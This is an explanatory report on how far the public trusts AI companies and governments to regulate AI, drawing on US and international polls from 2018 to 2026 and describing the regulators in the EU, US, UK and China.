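# Public trust in AI companies and in government, and what it means for oversight of AI

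## Trust, regulation and oversight: the terms and the institutions

Public trust in AI companies is how far people expect the developers of advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to act competently and in the public's interest. Public trust in government is how far they expect the same of the state. Both matter for AI regulation because a democratic government regulates companies in the public's name and needs some public support to do so.

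Most Americans doubt AI companies, most doubt the government, and most want the government to regulate AI more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults, in which 76% said that the government does too little to regulate AI, 71% did not trust big tech companies at all to do what is best for society, and 59% distrusted the national government. The two trust questions concerned the development of data centres, but *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found similar doubts about AI itself, with 67% having little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively and 59% having little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. In the first survey, at least 35% of respondents must have both wanted more regulation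 and distrusted the national government, because the shares holding each view (76% and 59%) add up to 135%.

### Trust, task confidence and trustworthiness

Scholars do not agree on one definition of trust. *The dimensionality of trust-relevant constructs in four institutional domains* starts with a common definition, that trust is a psychological state in which a person is willing to rely on someone else or be vulnerable to them. It then lists the many other things that researchers measure under the same name. Polls about AI mostly measure institutional trust in a narrower sense, as a person's expectation that an organisation will act competently and in the public's interest.

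Researchers usually divide the expectation into three parts. Competence means the organisation has the knowledge and ability to carry out its duties. Good intentions, which the literature calls benevolence or beneficence, means it acts in the best interest of citizens. Integrity means it is honest and keeps its commitments. *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* draws this list from earlier scales. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, describes a simpler division into "trust in competence" and "trust in intentions", which covers whether people see an institution as ethical and fair.

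People can trust an institution's intentions but not its competence, or the reverse, and pollsters do not all ask about the same one. The USC question about society's best interest concerns intentions, while Gottfried and colleagues' question about regulating effectively is more about competence. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey with one question of each kind about AI developers: whether they put safety over profits, and whether they can control all current and future versions of an AI. Someone who thinks the companies are brilliant but greedy might well answer no to the first and yes to the second. The difference also matters in practice, because hiring engineers can help a regulator that lacks expertise but does little for one that the public suspects of serving the industry.

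Task confidence is trust in an institution to do one named job. The OECD's international trust survey includes a question about this, quoted in *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust*, on how likely it is that the national government would regulate new technologies such as AI "appropriately to help businesses and citizens use them responsibly". Answers about a specific task can differ a good deal from answers about trust in general. Respondents in Bullock and colleagues' data rated their trust in governments as one part of AI systems at an average of 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint of 4. Their average agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI regulation effectively was above the midpoint, at 4.79. Bullock and colleagues averaged these two answers with a third into an index of "government trust", but they acknowledged that the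 items about power may measure perceived competence and not trust, so they also ran their analysis with the general item alone.

Trustworthiness is whether an institution deserves trust, and surveys of trust do not measure it. A driver who has used the same garage for years may trust it because she thinks its mechanics are honest and capable. If she still doubts that they can repair the battery of her new electric car, her task confidence is low. Someone would have to inspect the mechanics' work to find out whether they can repair it, because a poll of the garage's other customers would not settle the question. Polls about AI companies can likewise show that trust is low, but not whether that judgement is sound.

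### What people judge when they judge "the government"

Most pollsters ask about "the government" and seldom about a named regulator. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts* (2025), a report from a nonprofit that campaigns for better government, notes that many Americans associate the federal government with elected officials. In its survey, 33% trusted the federal government and 49% trusted civil servants, who do most regulatory work. A World Bank handbook chapter treats the usual measures of trust in government as largely stand-ins for trust in whoever currently governs.

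In American surveys, trust in government shifts with the president's party. Bell (2025), in *Public Trust in Government*, tracked the share of people who trust "the government in Washington" to do what is right always or most of the time. Between May 2024, under President Biden, and September 2025, under President Trump, that share fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. Part of this swing may be a response to the Trump administration's changes to federal agencies. But Bell found higher trust among supporters of the president's party in every period since the 1970s, which suggests that many respondents are rating the president. Gallup found the same split in 2025, and found that most of the long decline in trust was among people whose party is out of power.

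Opinions of individual agencies look different from opinions of government as a whole. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2026 in which Americans viewed eight of 12 agencies more favourably than unfavourably. The National Weather Service was viewed favourably by 72% and unfavourably by 13%, the Federal Reserve by 48% and 29%, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by 37% and 46%. Favourability is a looser measure than trust, but YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), which measured trust directly, also found a wide spread. Trust exceeded distrust by five points for the Food and Drug Administration, while distrust exceeded trust by four points for the Department of Homeland Security. A similar pattern appears outside the United States. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that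 40% of people across 33 member countries, excluding the United States, trust their national government, and that they tend to trust the police, the courts and the civil service significantly more.

None of the 12 agencies on Pew's list has the job of overseeing AI companies. Distrust of "the government" on AI is therefore weak evidence of how Americans would regard a specialised AI regulator, which might be viewed as favourably as the Weather Service or as unfavourably as the IRS.

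### Who oversees AI companies at the end of 2026

Regulation means making binding rules, and self-regulation means that companies write and enforce rules for themselves. Oversight means inspecting the companies and their systems, judging the findings and enforcing a decision. Rules can be in force for some time before there is any oversight. From August 2025, the European Union's AI Act imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, but the EU could not enforce those duties until a year later.

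**European Union.** The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's *European AI Office* page describes it as the foundation of a single AI governance system. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use the office to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The most advanced models carry extra duties related to large-scale harms such as biological incidents and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Other bodies share the enforcement of the rest of the Act. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU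 begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

**United States.** No federal agency has general responsibility for overseeing AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against them for unfair or deceptive practices, as it can against other businesses, and the federal government tests some models before release under a voluntary arrangement. States have passed their own laws, including a 2025 California law that requires safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers.

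The United Kingdom has no general AI law and no single AI regulator. Existing regulators, including those for data protection, communications and financial services, apply the laws they already enforce to AI in their fields. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models but has no statutory power to stop a release.

**China.** The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content, is the leading regulator and works with several ministries. Companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must register them and carry out a security assessment. China has no single comprehensive AI law.

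Europeans asked whether they trust the regulator of advanced AI models can judge an existing office, though it has only four months of enforcement behind it. The United States has no such regulator, so Americans asked the same question have to imagine one.

### Reading the survey evidence

A representative sample is a group of respondents whose answers can stand for those of a whole population. The surest way to get one is to draw people at random, so that everyone has a known chance of selection, and then weight the answers to correct for those who did not respond. A cheaper way is to recruit volunteers until the sample matches the census on traits such as age, sex and education. Researchers disagree about whether to call the second kind of sample representative. The Partnership for Public Service used quotas of this kind for *New survey finds Americans recognize the government's role in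 our nation's evolution* (2026) and said that the survey was not nationally representative. Bullock and colleagues recruited 1,099 people from commercial online panels to match census figures and called their data nationally representative. Volunteers who match the country on age and income may still differ from it in their familiarity with technology, which matters for a survey about AI.

The margin of error is how far a poll's percentage may plausibly be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is at most about 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. That gives 3.1 points for 1,000 people, the margin that Federal News Network's *The public's opinion of civil servants continues to climb* (2026) reports for a poll of that size. The margin is wider for a subgroup, such as 6.2 points for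 250 Republicans within a larger sample. A change between two polls is subject to the error in both, so with 1,000 people in each, a shift of less than about 4.4 points could easily be chance.

The margin of error does not cover the effect of question wording, which is often larger. In April 2025 the Partnership for Public Service found that 33% of Americans trusted the federal government. Bell reports a Pew figure of 17% in both February and September of that year. Pew asked how often the government can be trusted to do what is right, and counted only "just about always" and "most of the time" as trust. The Partnership reported trust, distrust and a neutral position. Differences in sampling may also explain some of the gap, which does not necessarily mean that trust rose sharply and then fell. Comparisons over time are most reliable within a single survey series that keeps the same wording.

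Correlation measures how closely two answers go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Bullock and colleagues' data, the correlation between seeing AI as risky and supporting a slowdown of AI development is 0.60, which is strong for survey answers. Seeing AI as risky may lead people to want a slowdown, people who already want one may be readier to call AI dangerous, or alarming news may increase both. A single survey conducted at one time cannot show which explanation is right. An experiment can provide better evidence, because the researcher varies one thing at random and measures what changes.

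Without an experiment, researchers use regression, which estimates the link between two answers among people who are alike in other measured respects. They often report the result as a standardised coefficient. This is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in a predictor when the other predictors are equal. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. Bullock and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.49 for perceived risk and support for a slowdown. They class coefficients below 0.20 as small and those above 0.50 as large. The standard deviations are 1.62 points for risk and 1.56 for support, both on seven-point scales, so 0.49 × 1.56 ≈ 0.76. Among people with the same age, income, politics and levels of trust, those who score 1.62 points higher on risk score about 0.76 points higher on support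 for a slowdown, on average. This doesn't prove that perceived risk causes the support, because people who match on everything in the questionnaire may differ in something it left out.

### Whether, who and how well

Much of the discussion of these polls conflates three questions: whether AI should be regulated, who should regulate it, and whether they would do it well.

*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. The pollsters also asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency for AI had 33%, AI companies and an international organisation each had 21%, and 17% of people trusted nobody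 on the list.

Answers about who should regulate AI depend heavily on the question's format. *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (MediaPost, 2026) covers a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74% of voters favoured regulation by a bipartisan government agency, more than double Navigator's figure for a new federal agency. The two results are compatible, because a person who ranks an agency fourth on a list may still welcome it when it is the only option offered. The word "bipartisan" probably also increases support.

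Gottfried and colleagues asked about effective regulation, which is a question of how well regulation is done, so their 67% should not be read as opposition to regulation. Nor should the 76% in the USC survey be read as confidence in the federal government. The USC wording also combines the question of whether more should be done with the question of who should do it, since anyone who says that the government does too little has accepted, at least for the interview, that the government should act. A respondent can consistently want stricter rules, prefer independent experts to apply them, and expect the present government to do the job badly.

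## What Americans say about AI companies, the government and regulation

The Pew Research Center survey of February 2026 is the fullest recent measure of Americans' confidence in the government and companies on AI. Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". They randomized the order of the two questions so that neither would consistently influence answers to the other.

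| Confidence | In the government | In companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A great deal | 1% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 4% | 6% |
| Some | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 38% |
| None | 26% | 21% |
| Not sure | 7% | 6% |

The headline figures, 67% for the government and 59% for companies, combine the people who answered "not too much" and "none". Only 5% have firm confidence in the government, and 8% in companies. A sizeable group has "some" confidence, and a pollster could fairly count them as either confident or not.

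Pew's main funder is its parent body, the Pew Charitable Trusts. The margin of error for the whole sample is 1.6 percentage points, but only about 3% of the people Pew first approaches answer a survey like this one, so Pew has to weight the results to correct for those who don't.

The two questions are about different jobs, so the answers don't necessarily show that Americans trust companies slightly more than the government. A diner may think that a restaurant cooks fairly responsibly and that the city's health inspectors are slow and disorganised, and still want the inspectors to decide whether the kitchen is clean.

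### Why polls with different winners can all be right

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government were in a public dispute over the safety of a new model. The survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults which side they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe", and 30% picked the government while 14% picked Anthropic (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026).

The government's lead of about two to one is among the 44% of respondents who took a side. The other 56% chose "I'm not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion", which was an option even though the question began with "If you had to pick".

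Many of the rest probably knew little about Anthropic. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the research firm Morning Consult, found that 73% of US adults had no opinion of the company in March and April 2026. Verasight also asked, without naming a company, who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. The government had a wider lead on that question, 49% to 15%, with 35% unsure.

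In Navigator Research's pick-three question of October 2026, 48% chose independent experts, more than chose the existing government, AI companies or a new federal agency that Navigator described as similar to the Food and Drug Administration.

One person could give all of these answers without contradicting herself, because Pew asks about each institution separately, Verasight asks her to choose between them for one task, and Navigator offers a longer list of options. A nurse, for example, might think that Congress is slow and that AI companies care mostly about profit. She tells Pew that she has "not too much" confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and gives companies the same rating. When Verasight asks who should judge an Anthropic model, she picks the government because she doesn't want a company to judge its own work. On Navigator's list she finds something she prefers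 to both, and picks independent experts along with the new agency.

Independent experts also do well in other polls. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in November and December 2025. In it, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, about twice the share for any government body. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) also describes trust in independent experts across party lines, and flat trust in government and industry.

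Independent experts may appeal to people partly because the word "independent" suggests a quality they find missing in the other options, and because nobody has yet seen these experts make an unpopular decision. Experts outside government also have no legal power over a company unless a government grants it, so the public's first choice would still require some action by a government the public doubts. Even when they could pick three options, 52% of Navigator's respondents did not pick the experts.

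### How the job changes the ranking

Across the polls that gave companies and the government the same job, the order of the two depends on what the job was.

| Poll | Job | Government | AI companies | Who paid or ran it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 20% trust (federal) | 15% trust | Anthropic |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | Use AI responsibly | −28 net trust (federal) | −14 net trust | Morning Consult |
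| Verasight, June 2026 | Judge whether one model is safe | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) | Verasight |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Have the final say in safety disputes | 49% | 15% | Verasight |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Regulate AI (pick three) | 33% (a new agency) | 21% | Navigator, a progressive project |

Net trust is the share of people who trust an institution minus the share who distrust it. Companies have higher net trust than the government in only one row, for using AI. The government has higher net trust for deciding, judging and regulating. Most people seem to think that whoever builds a product should not also judge its safety, even if they have a low opinion of those who could judge it instead.

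Who sponsored the polls does not appear to explain the pattern. Anthropic has an interest in looking trustworthy, but AI companies came last of all the institutions in its survey. Navigator, which publishes message guidance for campaigners, got similar results. Sponsors have more influence over which questions are asked than over the answers. Anthropic published its findings alongside its policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing, and Verasight used its poll partly to advertise its research services.

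Many Americans are also suspicious of the rules that AI companies propose. Verasight found that 43% of adults think these proposals are designed mainly to benefit the companies, for example by blocking competitors, while 9% think they are designed mainly to protect the public. A third said they did not know enough to judge.

### Between 5% and 44% trust the government on AI

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 5% of Americans trusted the government to regulate AI "a great deal" or "quite a bit", and 25% did if "some" trust is also counted. Two surveys from 2025 found higher levels of trust. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a figure of 31% from an Ipsos survey, and Poushter, Corichi and Fagan (2025) found in Pew's 25-country spring survey that 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

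Pew's figures best show the danger of comparing answers to different questions, because they all come from one organisation. In August 2024, 29% of Americans had at least some confidence in "the U.S. government" to regulate AI, and 25% did when Pew asked the same question in February 2026. The 44% from spring 2025 comes from a different question, about trust in one's own country, with different answer options. Public trust therefore almost certainly did not rise by 15 points and then fall by 19, as the three figures together would suggest.

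"My own country" is a warmer phrase than "the U.S. government", which brings to mind Washington and whoever runs it. "Trust" may also be easier to agree to than "confidence". Nobody tested the questions on random halves of one sample, so the size of each effect is unknown. Opinion may also have changed, since the spring 2025 survey came a few months after a change of president. But the 13-point gap between Pew and Ipsos within a single year is a reason to distrust any comparison between surveys that ask different questions. That includes the claim that Americans are unusually distrustful, unless people in all the countries compared answered the same question.

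Verasight ran one randomized test of wording, on a related subject. It described a bill that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. A random half of the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the bill, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), support was 69% without the name and 64% with it, and among Republicans it was 59% and 48%. Because the versions were assigned at random, the name is the likely cause of the 11-point drop among Republicans.

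### AI companies and AI brands

Americans give more favorable answers in polls about individual AI companies than in polls about the industry. Morning Consult regularly asks whether people trust each of ten leading AI brands to do the right thing. Laughlin reports that the brands' net trust averaged +8.5 in April 2026, while AI companies as a group stood at −14 on using AI responsibly a few weeks later.

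Much of the difference comes from people who have no view. On average, 58% of adults had no opinion of a given brand. Google's Gemini did best in March and April, with 38% trusting it and 15% distrusting it, compared with 32% and 23% for OpenAI and 17% and 9% for Anthropic. 80% didn't know Elon Musk's xAI or were indifferent to it. People who know a brand often use its product, so their answers may partly reflect their views of the product. A question about "AI companies" in general also draws answers from people who mainly associate AI with job losses and fake videos.

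Over the year to April 2026, seven of the ten brands lost net trust. Gemini gained six points, while xAI lost 5.5. Chatbot use continued to rise over the same period despite the decline in trust.

Americans trust the leaders of AI companies less than the brands. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much" and 3% had a lot. In Laughlin's report, 12% agreed that the leaders of US AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy.

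Americans rate some industries worse than AI companies. When Verasight asked whether various industries do more good or more harm, 37% said AI companies do more harm and 27% said they do more good. The share saying more harm was 51% for social media companies and 75% for tobacco companies. Oil and gas companies rated close to AI companies, and banks rated much better.

### Who should run the most capable systems

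In a survey by the research organisation RAND, people were much less settled in their views on institutions than on oversight itself. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) questioned 2,000 adults from RAND's national panel in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They first asked how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, meaning those that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave a rating of 6 or higher, and 48% gave a 10. The 48% is better evidence of strong feeling, because a 6 is barely past the middle of the scale.

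They then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a substantive option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

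Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people with no opinion. That is plausible, because their list had no "don't know" option, and large groups in other polls say they are unsure when offered that choice. But people who had considered every option and trusted none of them could also have chosen "none of the above". Some of them may have wanted a non-profit organisation, which an earlier question about monitoring had mentioned as an example of a responsible overseer. The list included neither non-profits nor independent experts.

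The verb in the survey question matters even more, because managing and operating AI is different from regulating it. Sargent and colleagues present the answers as views on who should oversee advanced AI, and they argue that the public finds it easier to think about who runs a system than about how to design a regulator. But someone might want utilities and the state to run a nuclear power station in partnership, with a separate inspectorate to oversee it. The popularity of partnerships in this survey is therefore no evidence that Americans want companies to share in regulating themselves.

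A regression in the same study links the two questions. It estimates the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above", meaning the probability of choosing that option divided by the probability of choosing "none of the above". The comparison is among people of the same sex, generation and income band who hold similar views about American and Chinese leadership in AI. Each extra point that a person gave to the importance of monitoring went with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership (the coefficient is 0.208, and e^0.208 ≈ 1.23), 12% higher odds of choosing the US government and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. There was no clear link for public-private partnerships.

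People who care most about monitoring lean towards international bodies and, more weakly, towards the government. By contrast, each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI was associated with 14% higher odds of choosing the US government and 11% higher odds of choosing private firms, but had no clear relation to choosing a multinational partnership. Concern about monitoring and concern about China are both common. In the same sample, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher.

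### How strong the demand for regulation is

When asked about AI regulation in general terms, about two thirds of Americans say that the government has done too little or that they want more regulation. In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Asked how much the government had done to regulate AI, 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Navigator found in October that 66% wanted more regulation.

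Majorities are larger when polls ask about particular rules. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Verasight found 89% support for publishing safety test results, 89% for independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 81% for letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

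Part of the difference comes from the answer options. Verasight's respondents could support or oppose each rule but couldn't say they were unsure, and a mildly interested person will usually support something called safety testing. More than half chose "not familiar enough" when another question in the same survey offered it. Quinnipiac's question is more demanding because it mentions a drawback, but the drawback is vague and affects "AI development" rather than the respondent. People who accept slower development in general might answer differently if asked about a delayed medical tool or a higher price.

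A majority would go further than regulation. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% of respondents chose slowing down, and 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. Labow (2026) reports similar views in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

People who are enthusiastic about AI are less likely to want more regulation, but many still do. In Annenberg's spring survey, 83% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little. Among those who expected it to be very positive, 43% said the same, and 53% thought the current level was about right. Navigator found that 62% of frequent AI users and 57% of people who love the technology wanted more regulation. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted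 AI companies more than other people did, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the whole sample.

The demand has probably grown, but not by much. Navigator's 66% was six points higher than its December 2025 result. According to Navigator Research's *Who Do Americans Trust*, its April 2026 survey had a main sample of 1,000 registered voters from an opt-in online panel. If the December and October polls were about that size, chance alone could easily produce a shift of up to 4.4 points.

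Annenberg's survey is better suited to detecting change because it questioned mostly the same people both times. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the share who said "too little" at 68% in June and July, up 2.5 points from the spring. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so the data are compatible with no change. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the average rise was 3.4 points, and the interval again just includes zero. The survey could detect a large shift, since it recorded a rise of almost 12 points in opposition to new data centres in people's own areas over the same four months.

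In the newest of these polls, the University of Southern California survey that Millman wrote up in November 2026, 76% said that the government does too little, eight points above Annenberg's summer figure. But the two surveys used different samples and questionnaires, so comparing them cannot establish a trend, and neither can comparing the Pew and Ipsos figures. The safest reading is that about two thirds or more of Americans wanted more regulation throughout 2026, and that the share may have grown a little.

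Far fewer Americans have a firm view on which level of government should act. Annenberg found in the spring that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure.

### From 2018 to 2026

Americans were wary of the bodies that might oversee AI long before ChatGPT. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) describes a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 adults, funded by the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the philanthropic foundation Good Ventures. Each respondent rated their confidence in five bodies, drawn at random from a list of 15, to manage the development and use of AI in the best interests of the public.

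Among Americans, 41% had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in tech companies to manage AI, and 26% had that much in the federal government. No institution on the list had the confidence of a majority to manage AI. University researchers ranked highest for developing AI, at 50%, and the US military had 49%.

Respondents had less confidence in individual companies than in "tech companies" as a category, whereas Morning Consult's tracking found the opposite. Facebook came last, with more than four in ten respondents having no confidence in it to develop AI. The survey took place soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. However, a pilot survey in 2017 had already found Facebook far behind the other companies.

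In 2018, tech companies led the federal government by 15 points in public trust to manage AI. In Anthropic's survey of late 2025, which also used YouGov's panel and described a similar task, AI companies trailed the federal government by five. Taken at face value, trust fell by six points for the government and by 26 for the companies. The comparison is rough because "tech companies" in 2018 included firms that people knew for phones, search and shopping, while "AI companies" in 2025 brought to mind a narrower industry with a worse reputation. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had also just read a list of everyday uses of AI, such as translation and blocking spam, that were unlikely to alarm them.

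Pew's repeated question measures change much more reliably, though it goes back only to August 2024. Between then and February 2026, the share of Americans with "not too much" confidence in the government or none at all rose from 62% to 67%. The share with none at all rose from 21% to 26%, while "not too much" stayed at 41%. For companies, the combined share was 59% both times, and no single answer changed by more than two points.

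These totals have stayed steady while the two parties have moved sharply in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the share in each party with little or no confidence. Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.

| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
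| | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| | All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| | All adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |

Republicans and Democrats changed their opinions in opposite directions, so the totals moved less than opinion within either party. Republicans made up 45% of adults in the 2026 sample and Democrats 49%. For the government, a nine-point fall among Republicans takes about 4 points off the total, and a 20-point rise among Democrats adds about 10. The net rise of roughly 6 points is close to the 5 that Pew observed. For AI companies, one party's shift removes 3 points and the other's adds 3, so the total did not change over the 18 months even though opinion in both parties did.

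### Are people rating the president?

President Biden was in office in August 2024 and President Trump in February 2026. The obvious explanation for the reversal is that people asked about "the U.S. government" judge the president's party and have no particular view of regulators. Rearranging the same figures can test this explanation.

| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 2026 |
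| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters of the president's party | 54% | 61% |
| Supporters of the other party | 70% | 74% |
| Gap | 16 points | 13 points |

The reversal disappears when the results are grouped by which party is in power. In both years, supporters of the party out of power were more doubtful, by a similar margin. Democrats and Republicans also have nearly the same average across the two years, 64% and 65.5%, so neither party seems naturally more sceptical. The explanation predicts both results.

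Which party holds the presidency does not explain the level of doubt. Most supporters of the president's own party lacked confidence in the government both times, and doubt rose by several points in both rows of the table. A Republican who approves of President Trump may still think that federal agencies cannot keep up with AI. Confidence in AI regulation also swung somewhat less than general trust. In Bell's figures, trust in "the government in Washington" fell by 26 points among Democrats and rose by 15 among Republicans between 2024 and 2025, compared with a fall of 20 and a rise of nine for confidence in AI regulation. The questions and dates differ, but people seem to carry much of their feeling about the president over to AI regulation, and also to hold a more stable doubt about the government's ability to regulate AI.

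People may instead have been responding to policy. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and Democrats may have noticed that federal policy had become less strict. Because the president and the policy changed together, Pew's two surveys cannot separate their effects. Partisanship more easily explains why doubt fell among Republicans, unless many of them consider lighter rules more effective.

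Questions about what powers the government should have are less about its present performance, so they offer another check on whether Americans think of the president whenever they hear "government". In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes, and 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans would let it block a risky system. Democrats would probably have been more reluctant to give the government this authority if they had been thinking of the president. Republicans stood out only on the question about the live dispute, where 38% of them trusted the government to judge the model and 9% trusted Anthropic.

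The questions about regulation follow the same pattern. In the summer, Annenberg asked whether the government "has done" too little, which is a question about its record. The parties were 22 points apart, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying too little. When Navigator asked whether people wanted more regulation, the gap was 13 points, with 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour. The samples differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

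Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled various issues better than President Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. Annenberg stresses that this 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue it covered, and that 24% of people, more than on any other issue, thought the two would have done about the same. The gap is still very large, and only about ten points narrower than the gap on immigration and the economy. A question that names two rival candidates will bring out party loyalty on almost any issue.

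The explanation fits AI companies least well. Presidents don't run them, yet Democrats and Republicans nearly agreed about them in 2024 and differed by 12 points in 2026. Part of that split emerged between October 2025 and April 2026. Using Morning Consult's tracking, Laughlin found that Democrats' average net trust in the leading AI brands fell from above 12 to 7.4 over that period, while the Republican figure held near 18. Trust was also much higher among people who approve of President Trump (19.2) than among those who disapprove (7.1).

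Democrats may have come to see the companies as allies of the administration. They may also be reacting to AI itself, since in Annenberg's spring survey 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. These polls don't show how much each reason contributes. Repeating Pew's question under a Democratic president would help. If partisanship is the reason, Democrats' doubts about the government should fall, but Democrats who are worried about jobs would still have no reason to think better of the companies.

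## How trust in governments and companies differs between countries

Americans trust their government on AI less than people in most other countries trust theirs, but the size of the gap varies by survey. In a spring 2025 survey across 25 countries, Pew asked 3,605 Americans and 28,333 adults elsewhere whom they trust to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% had "a lot" or "some" trust in their own country to do this (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

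India came first with 89%, including 71% who had a lot of trust. Greece came last with 22%. The United States, at 44%, ranked above only Japan, Italy, Brazil, Argentina and Greece.

Pew also asked people in every country about the EU, the United States and China.

| Trust to regulate AI effectively | Own country | EU | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
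| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Canada | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

Greeks and Nigerians trust all three foreign powers more than their own country. They probably know their own government's failings well and judge the others by reputation. People's trust in a foreign regulator closely follows their general opinion of the country or bloc it belongs to. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. Few people could have been judging the EU's record on advanced AI, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until that August.

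### Party, ideology and enthusiasm for AI

In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, two months into President Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats.

Ideology matters more for views of foreign regulators. In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the United States more than people on the left did, and the gap was widest in Australia, at 53% to 15%. The pattern was reversed for the EU. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted the EU on AI, compared with 61% of people on the right. In Germany, 43% of people who liked the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of those who did not. Dutch and German voters' views of the EU as an AI regulator therefore depend a lot on what they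 think of the EU in general, and perhaps not much on what they think of AI.

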